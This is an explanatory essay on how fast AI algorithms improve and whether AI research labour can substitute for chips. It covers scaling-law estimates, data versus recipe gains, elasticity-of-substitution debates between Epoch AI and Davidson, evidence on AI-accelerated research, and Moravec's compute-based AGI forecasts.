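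Sherry and Thompson studied more than 100 families of algorithms in 2021 and found that many had hardly improved at all. For problems with a million inputs, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware. The share depends on the size of the problem, because a better algorithm often saves more on a bigger one. Sorting a list by comparing every item with every other takes about *n*² steps, while a good method takes about *n* log₂ *n*. The good method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and 50,000 times as fast for a million. Its advantage therefore grows as bigger computers let people sort longer lists, even if the algorithm stays the same.

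Early work on neural networks also found large gains. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt well-known image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, took 44 times less training compute by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, kept its size and modernised only how it was trained, which cut its error rate by 60%.

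### Measuring progress in language models

Repeating the swap with language models would mean training old designs on today's largest clusters, which would cost far too much. Ho and colleagues used statistics instead. They started from a scaling law that relates a model's loss *L*, its average error in predicting the next piece of text, to its number of parameters *N* and the amount of text *D* in its training data:

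*L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β*

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues then let both terms also shrink with the year of publication *Y*, counted from a base year *Y*₀:

*L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))*

Each year of progress therefore has the same effect as using a larger model and more data. Effective model size doubles every (α ÷ *a*) × ln 2 years, and effective data every (β ÷ *b*) × ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add. For example, if effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 13, effective compute would double every 1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/13) = 8.4 months.

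The team collected results from around 200 papers and tested 25 models itself, which gave 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, all with scores on at least one of three standard collections of text. Its best estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×, and forecasters usually round it to 3×. A later calculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5× and 64×.

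At this rate, training would have become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2014 and 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which accounts for nearly three-fifths of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. Ho and colleagues are cautious about the 22,000 figure because no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000×.

The estimate has two deeper problems. Developers adopted better methods and bought more compute during the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate a lot in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

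The other problem is that the formula assumes a year of progress helps small and large training runs by the same factor. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, so that newer methods gain more from scale. These fitted the data almost as well as the version they chose, so the data can't show whether progress comes each year regardless of scale or requires developers to use more compute.

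### Higher estimates from newer models

The 3× covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now spend much more effort on later stages, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, captured some of that progress by using benchmark results instead of prediction error. The difficulty is that the best models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark. The team therefore put 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, onto a single scale:

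*score = σ(slope × (capability of the model − difficulty of the benchmark))*

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores at once puts models on the same scale even if they have no benchmarks in common. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this method.

A second equation turns capability into efficiency:

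*capability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

The constant *k* measures how much a model gains from compute alone, and *b* measures the quality of its methods and data. Each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(annual rise in *b* ÷ *k*). The main estimate was 6× a year, but estimates ranged from 2× to 50× depending on which family of models the team used to find *k*. The range is wide because *k* is in the exponent, so halving *k* would turn 6× into at least 36×.

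Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, determined *k* in the main analysis. He preferred a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then drew a line through those models to measure how fast the compute fell.

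The average across the score levels, weighted by how much he trusted each one, was 57× a year, and the median was 16×. A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba supports rates of this size. The newer model came out about seven and a half months after the older one and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute.

The individual lines are much less reassuring, ranging from 2× to 30,000× a year. A reader suspected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, both widely thought to have used compute wastefully, had inflated the result. When Scher left them out, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so they were not the main cause of the high result. His overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

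Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of these estimates by Anson Ho, gives an example of how badly such lines can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that training becomes 5¹², or 244 million, times as efficient each year, but the gap existed because OpenAI had better methods than xAI at the time.

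### What each estimate measures

Scher's figures are high partly because he measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. These developers know the goal is possible and often know roughly how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the language model BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute needed to train BERT first.

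The rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier matters more for the date of AGI, because nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet. It is also harder to measure, because it requires estimating how much more compute developers a few years ago would have needed to match today's best model with their own methods.

Better algorithms also make finished models cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the price of running a benchmark to the score and the date, using data from April 2024 onward. Better chips and smaller profit margins lower prices too. To exclude the effect of margins, the team looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a price drop of about 3× a year due to algorithms. Among all models, the price fell 31× a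 year for the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science, but only 1.7× for the lowest.

| Estimate | What falls each year | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training compute for a given prediction error | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute for a given capability | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Lowest training compute yet used to reach a given score | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
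| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a model with a given score, apart from hardware | 3× | 1.7× to 31× by score, before removing hardware and margins |

The two 3× figures measure different things, so neither confirms the other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from early 2026, argues that their agreement is a coincidence and that distillation explains most of the savings in running models. If so, the second 3× is weak evidence of how fast frontier models can improve.

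Ho's best guess in the review is that training becomes about 10× as efficient each year, counting later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2× and 50×. He calls the evidence shoddy. One of the cleaner comparisons gives a lower figure, between 2× and 5× a year. It compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

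Faster algorithmic progress makes Moore's Law less important, provided that this progress doesn't itself depend on more computing. If chip price-performance stopped improving but spending kept growing, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would arrive about seven months later with algorithms improving 2× a year, about five months later at 3×, and a little over two months later at 10×.

### Progress from better data

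GPT-2 came out in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. An improvement of 10× a year would have made training nearly a million times as efficient over that period, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. If the gain was really that large, something other than new architectures must explain most of it.

Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, thinks most of the progress comes from better data. He considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for whatever remains after researchers subtract the effect of compute. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the pages heavily, adjust the mix of subjects and add text that other models have written for training. They also pay a great deal for data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 can't distinguish better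 data from better use of the same data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much compute was saved by better data and how much by better recipes for building and training models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7.

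Together, the two savings came to 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, rather than the 44× that multiplying them would give. That is much slower than 3× a year, and Patel and Han give several reasons. They left out better ways of splitting text into pieces, may not have picked the best recipe and data of each year, and worked at a scale where some improvements have little effect. Much of the research on model design aimed to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which doesn't help small runs.

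Their result for data may not carry over to large models either. A small model has little capacity, and poor text takes up room it needs for better text. A large model can absorb almost everything, and strict filtering can even hurt it by leaving too little text. Also, most of the collections Patel and Han compared were selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get.

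If data explains much of the gain, progress depends less on chips than the term "algorithmic" suggests, but a shortage of good text could limit it. Text written by models might make up for the shortage. Patel and Han didn't test that possibility, though it may matter more than anything they did test.

### Gains that grow with scale

The other explanation for fast measured progress is that a few improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. Suppose that method B replaces method A, and that the advantage of B depends on scale:

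*small run: B needs 10²⁰ FLOP and A needs 2 × 10²⁰ for the same result, so B is 2× as efficient*

*large run: B needs 10²⁴ FLOP and A needs 2 × 10²⁵ for the same result, so B is 20× as efficient*

If training compute grows 5× a year, developers using B get from the small run to the large one in 5.7 years. Over that time, the measured gain over A rises tenfold, or about 1.5× a year. A researcher who plotted the gain would see steady algorithmic progress, even though everyone adopted B at the start and the algorithms haven't improved since. If training runs had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOP, the gain would have stayed at 2×.

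Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this pattern in the history of language models. They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers replace one modern component of a model with its older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Most components reduced compute by a factor of less than two. All the changes together, including the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 in small models. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, so estimates that combine separately measured improvements are likely to be too high.

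Published estimates for the untested improvements are about 2× for models that activate only part of their network at a time, 3× for data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these by the tested gains gives a total of about 76×. The statistical estimate for the same era was 22,000×, almost 300 times as much.

To find the missing factor, the team trained models of different sizes and compared how they improved with compute. The older type of network, the LSTM, reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier pieces directly. Ten times the compute cut a transformer's avoidable error by 19% and an LSTM's by 14%. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, and it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. A transformer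 without the refinements made since 2017 improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so those refinements gave a roughly fixed saving.

The benefit of a second improvement, a better division of compute between model size and training data, also depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most additional compute for larger models and little for more data. Under their rule, a developer with 10,000 times the compute would train a model about 830 times as large on only 12 times as much text. DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and training data should grow in about equal proportion, which here means roughly 100-fold each. The old rule wasted little compute near the scale where OpenAI had tested it, but wasted more the further developers went beyond that scale.

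Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical scale of notable models in 2023.

| Improvement | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

This total amounts to 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. It explains much of the faster progress that Ho and colleagues found, but the two are not quite comparable because the 22,000× covers only the nine years from 2014.

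The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of interest. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. If the measured small-scale results stayed fixed but the difference between the two rates of improvement were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485× to about 36,000×. Researchers also have far more practice tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did. But in all these variations, the two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the gain.

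The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. If developers build ever larger transformers with the same methods, the models' efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant 2× relative to ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend is partly predicting that developers will keep buying more compute.

### If computing stopped growing

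Much of algorithmic progress may depend on growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, algorithms had made training only about 20× as efficient at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the typical scale around 2013 on their trend for notable models. A developer who stayed at that scale would have seen training become about 1.3× as efficient each year, compared with 2.1× for one who kept up with the trend. On a log scale, 20× is 37% of the 3,360× total gain for the developer who kept up, so growth in compute was responsible for the other 63%.

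Applying that split to the usual estimate of 3× a year gives a rough idea of how a slowdown would affect progress. The part that doesn't depend on scale would continue at 3^0.37, or 1.5× a year. The rest would speed up or slow down with the growth of training compute. The table shows the yearly growth of effective compute and the time needed for a thousandfold gain.

| | Growth of training compute | Effective compute if algorithms always improve 3× | Effective compute if 63% of the gain depends on scale |
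|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 5× | 15× (2.6 years) | 15× (2.6 years) |
| Chips stop improving, spending keeps growing | 3.4× | 10× (3.0 years) | 8.6× (3.2 years) |
| Chips keep improving, spending stays flat | 1.49× | 4.5× (4.6 years) | 2.7× (7.1 years) |
| Chips stop improving, spending stays flat | none | 3× (6.3 years) | 1.5× (17 years) |

Whether algorithmic progress depends on scale matters little while budgets keep growing, but a great deal if they are flat. With growing budgets, a freeze in price-performance would delay the thousandfold gain by about eight months if progress depends on scale, instead of five if it doesn't. With flat budgets, better chips would be the only source of growth in compute, and losing them would delay the gain by ten years instead of 20 months. The importance of Moore's Law to AGI therefore depends largely on how much algorithmic progress comes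 from bigger training runs.

The 63% is a guess about the future based on one decade dominated by a single invention, the transformer. The next important idea might help small models just as much as large ones. Better data also improves models without an increase in scale, and if Patel and Han are right, it may help small models more. Ho points out that AI systems improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress depends on scale. Reasoning probably explains part of that improvement. Early reasoning models did as well on some benchmarks as if they had been trained with about ten times the compute, although they cost much more to run.

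However, reasoning would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. Developers had to build larger models before the method became useful, and a technique that works only at large scale can look useless in a small test. If compute had stopped growing in 2019, researchers might have had the idea and dropped it.

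## Whether better algorithms can replace more hardware

Researchers find most algorithmic improvements by running experiments on chips. If the stock of chips stopped growing, how much algorithmic progress slowed would depend on whether more researchers, human or AI, could make up for the missing computing power.

### Why research needs chips

Nobody has a theory of neural networks good enough to predict which changes will help, so researchers test a change by training one small model with it and another without it. If the change helps, they repeat the test at larger sizes, because an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. These trials use most of a laboratory's research computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of the computing OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went into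 final training runs.

Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, fits this pattern.

AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the stock of chips is fixed, agents can only use more computing by taking it from other work, possibly experiments.

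### A formula for trading researchers against chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any mix of inputs. Most of the debate about AI research uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

*research output = [a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ*

Research output here means the pace at which algorithms improve, and *a* is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If researchers' pay rises 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is 1, the formula becomes compute^a × labour^(1 − a).

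Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights, compute stays fixed at 1, and AI agents multiply research labour by 100:

*σ = 0.5: 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) = 2.0*

*σ = 1: 100^0.5 = 10*

*σ = 2: (0.5 + 0.5 × 100^0.5)² = 30*

When the elasticity is below 1, output also has a ceiling that adding labour cannot raise. At an elasticity of 0.5 the ceiling is 2, so the hundredfold increase already achieves nearly all the possible gain.

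Equal weights are only a convenient assumption. If laboratories minimise their costs, each input's weight equals its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, so the last column of the table gives compute a weight of two-thirds.

| Elasticity | Output with 100× the labour, equal weights | Ceiling with unlimited labour, equal weights | Output with 100× the labour, two-thirds weight on compute |
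|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.7 | 3.7× | 5× | 2.2× |
| 1 | 10× | none | 4.6× |
| 2 | 30× | none | 16× |

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a guess by a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models that the programme would move about five times faster with ten times the compute. This is close to the 4.6 times that the formula gives with an elasticity of 1 and the heavier, two-thirds weight on compute. However, it is one person's guess and does not cover the effect of adding labour.

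### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated the average wage, the rental price of compute, the number of employees and the amount of research compute. They then examined how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

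Computing became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the laboratories increased compute per employee more than proportionally. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The input is then the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace those experiments with people. The estimated elasticity of substitution fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically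 indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year implies that research compute was about nine times training compute, although the definitions may differ. An error in the ratio doesn't affect the estimates if it is the same every year, but both could be wrong if the ratio has changed.

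The second estimate is affected more, because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The regression is also partly circular, because it uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, and research compute is assumed to be one-third of training compute. So the fact that it explains 98% of the variation is no reason to prefer it.

The first estimate isn't very robust either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but only values below 1 imply a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be about 325 times the present pace, so high that it might not matter for years.

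### The case that compute is the bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that researchers can't keep making progress for long without more experiments. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about 3–4× a year. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence. It also points out that better programming tools have automated much research work for decades without causing an explosion of discoveries, which is what one would expect if the tasks not yet automated limited the pace of research.

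Epoch AI uses an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing of how easily machines replace workers. At that value, with equal weights and without more chips, algorithms could never improve more than about five times as fast as they do now. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research and that the elasticity there might be 1 or higher.

The matching growth rates are suggestive, but staff numbers at the leading laboratories have also grown 2–3× a year, so the figures would look much the same if staff growth had driven most of the progress.

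### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson replied to Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His most important argument is that research depends on the number of experiments, which can grow even if the stock of chips doesn't. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. Algorithmic progress would then keep increasing the supply of experiments, which was expected to run out.

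A sceptic can answer that experiments have to grow with the frontier. An algorithm that reduces the computing needed for test models also makes the largest models more capable, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. If near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it hasn't. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero but a weaker one against an elasticity of 0.7, since the laboratories were hiring quickly during that time and the new researchers may have compensated for the decline in experiments.

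Davidson also expects abundant AI researchers to use computing more carefully. They could choose experiments better, catch bugs before a run begins, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from small models. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee. Studies of manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers and don't cover workers who become much smarter or think much faster. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies typically varies only about twofold, so they don't cover hundredfold changes either.

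Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings hard to believe. An elasticity of 0.7 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about fivefold on today's chips. He thinks the maximum speedup is probably above 30-fold, which with equal weights means an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited chips would hardly slow progress during the first hundredfold or thousandfold increase in AI labour, compared with an elasticity of 1, but they would matter a great deal later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

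He bases his view of the maximum on conversations with AI researchers and his own list of ways to save compute, so he admits that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. But Epoch AI's 0.7 isn't based on AI research. Newer theory hasn't resolved the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI that improves its own algorithms, but leaves out the possibility that a lack of compute for experiments would stop this improvement.

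### How much compute past discoveries took

The record of past inventions gives Davidson's view more support. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 methods that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining. For each, he estimated the compute used for the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight Nvidia P100 chips. One H100 at 40% utilization could repeat them in a little over a day.

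Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computation to test, because they rearrange a calculation without changing its result. Some of them still required many chips. ZeRO, which splits the data structures used to train a model among processors, needed hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second, equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett also found that researchers could have made about half of the discoveries with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with no more than eight H100s. These figures may overstate how many discoveries a limit would have prevented, because researchers short of compute would have designed experiments that needed less of it.

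They may also understate it, because published papers leave out most failed experiments and the later tests that convinced developers to use a method in a large model. Barnett's list doesn't include secret methods from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also doesn't weight discoveries by their value, so half the methods could have provided much more or much less than half of the progress.

The compute used for a discovery has been growing about 2.5× a year, excluding the methods that needed almost none. If that continues, the median discovery will use 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Eight H100s at 40% utilization would take ten years to perform that much computation, but the 700,000 H100-equivalents at Amazon's New Carlisle data centre could do it in an hour. By about 2035, the requirement would be a thousand times higher, and the same site would need six weeks per discovery. A laboratory that could never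 buy another chip would therefore have several years before the typical published discovery became hard to run on its existing hardware, although failed attempts would shorten that time.

Researchers would also look for different algorithms if their compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms may have favoured large training runs partly because developers expected those runs to keep growing. Developers therefore had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. No one knows how many such methods exist.

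### What slower chips would do to algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues offer a model for estimating the indirect effect of a hardware slowdown. In it, research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency grows at a fixed multiple of that rate. They put the multiple at about 1, since staff, experiment compute and algorithmic efficiency have all grown roughly 3× a year.

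The table applies this to several illustrative scenarios, which don't come from the paper. It gives people a third of the weight and compute two-thirds, and assumes that AI systems don't help with the research.

| | Yearly growth of staff | Yearly growth of experiment compute | Algorithmic efficiency eventually grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| Chips stop improving, spending keeps growing | 3× | 2× | 2.3× |
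| Chips keep improving, budgets stay flat | none | 1.49× | 1.3× |
| Chips stop improving, budgets stay flat | none | none | ever more slowly |

In the second row, effective compute would eventually grow 7.8× a year, rather than the 10× it would grow if algorithms kept improving 3× a year. At 7.8×, a thousandfold gain would take 3.4 years, ten months longer than on recent trends. The actual delay would be between five and ten months, because algorithmic progress would take time to slow down. If budgets were flat, only better chips would keep algorithmic progress from fading.

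These results depend on leaving out AI systems that do research. If AI can multiply research labour without more chips, algorithms could improve much faster than the last two rows suggest.

### How much AI speeds up research now

Laboratories publish most of the evidence on this question themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Researchers who run experiments were also running a record number per person. But OpenAI's compute had grown too, so agents may not explain the whole increase. People had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" and expects it may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

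In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell 59% in a week. Researchers used the idle chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of experiments waiting. The episode fits the view that compute limits research, but it doesn't show how much progress additional chips would have brought.

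Anthropic's figures, which Cunningham and colleagues collect, show larger gains. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers in 64% of comparisons of research decisions, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside companies can show how much AI is speeding up its own development, since public benchmarks test only what models can do.

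Lines of code are a poor measure of research, however. People also judge their own productivity badly, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Technical workers in METR's own survey claimed a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times. Work can also pile up at other stages. Anthropic's staff now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

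The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is still rising by 14 points a year. If research had become several times faster, the score should be rising faster too. But new methods take months to reach a released model, so the newest gains may not have appeared yet.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI now speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate without additional people or chips. They measure AI's ability on the Capabilities Index, where raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. If the multiple is 1, a 15% rise in research effort makes algorithms 15% more efficient in the long run. A model that is one point better must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next point. If it raises effort by less, each round adds less than the one before, and progress slows unless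 the laboratory adds people or chips.

To estimate the actual effect, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at the start of that period and used Anthropic's fourfold gain for the end, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

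They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure, which is self-reported, is very likely too high. It also describes only engineers' work, which is one part of research effort.

The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. It is based on algorithms becoming 3× as efficient each year. If the true rate were 10×, which is Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training, the same growth in research effort would have produced about twice as much progress on a log scale. The threshold would then fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9% gain. So the finding that the loop is too weak depends on two numbers that outsiders know only roughly.

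Tests on a small problem give an independent reason to doubt that AI labour can replace chips. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each further 1% improvement. METR gave six AI models the same task and a budget of up to $10,000. They found some improvements cheaply, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents ran out of good ideas while they still had money for experiments, so a shortage of compute doesn't explain the result. At least on this task, more AI labour of the present quality couldn't even replace skilled people.

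### What would settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill think the debate needs experiments more than further arguments. A laboratory could give some teams extra researchers, some extra compute and some both, and then compare how much each team improved its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the extra labour, which would be cheaper. Laboratories could also ask managers what they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the compute, which would be cheaper still.

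The managers' answers probably wouldn't help much. With equal weights and compute held fixed, doubling labour raises output 1.33-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, and no survey can detect such a small difference. Multiplying labour by ten raises output 1.8-fold and 4.3-fold respectively, which a good experiment could tell apart. Laboratories could hardly have tried a tenfold increase with people, but they can with agents, if the agents are good enough to count as researchers and running them doesn't take chips away from the teams' experiments.

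A plateau in spending would create a natural experiment. If compute is the bottleneck, a laboratory's yearly gains in training efficiency should shrink within a few years of its compute levelling off, however many agents it runs. If Davidson is right, the gains should hold steady or increase. Outsiders could tell which is happening only if they knew how much compute recent models took to train, and developers have published little about that since 2024. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that nearly all the useful evidence about automated AI research depends on what companies choose to release.

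## Forecasts that wait for enough computing power

The end of Moore's Law matters most to forecasters who expect AGI to follow once developers have enough computing power. They estimate how much computing AGI needs, project how much developers will have in each future year, and read off the date when the two meet. If computing grows at a steady rate, the wait is:

*years to wait = log₁₀(compute needed ÷ compute available now) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year*

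The faster computing grows, the less it matters if a forecast underestimates how much AGI needs. If AGI needs ten times as much as estimated, it arrives almost seven years late if computing doubles every two years, but only ten months late if effective compute grows 15× a year.

### Moravec and the retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, knew that a robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion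 (10¹⁴) instructions a second. He thought human-like robots would make economic sense once a computer that fast cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

He had been making such estimates for over 20 years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he had estimated the requirement at a trillion operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised it to 10 trillion, which he expected a $10,000 computer to deliver by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the requirement tenfold again and lowered the computer's assumed price to $1,000, but his forecast date hardly changed, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected.

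His hardware forecast has held up well. Grace (2015) found that prices were fairly consistent with his extrapolation. By the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second, almost exactly his figure. This comparison makes his forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, since he was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer and the price of the whole machine.

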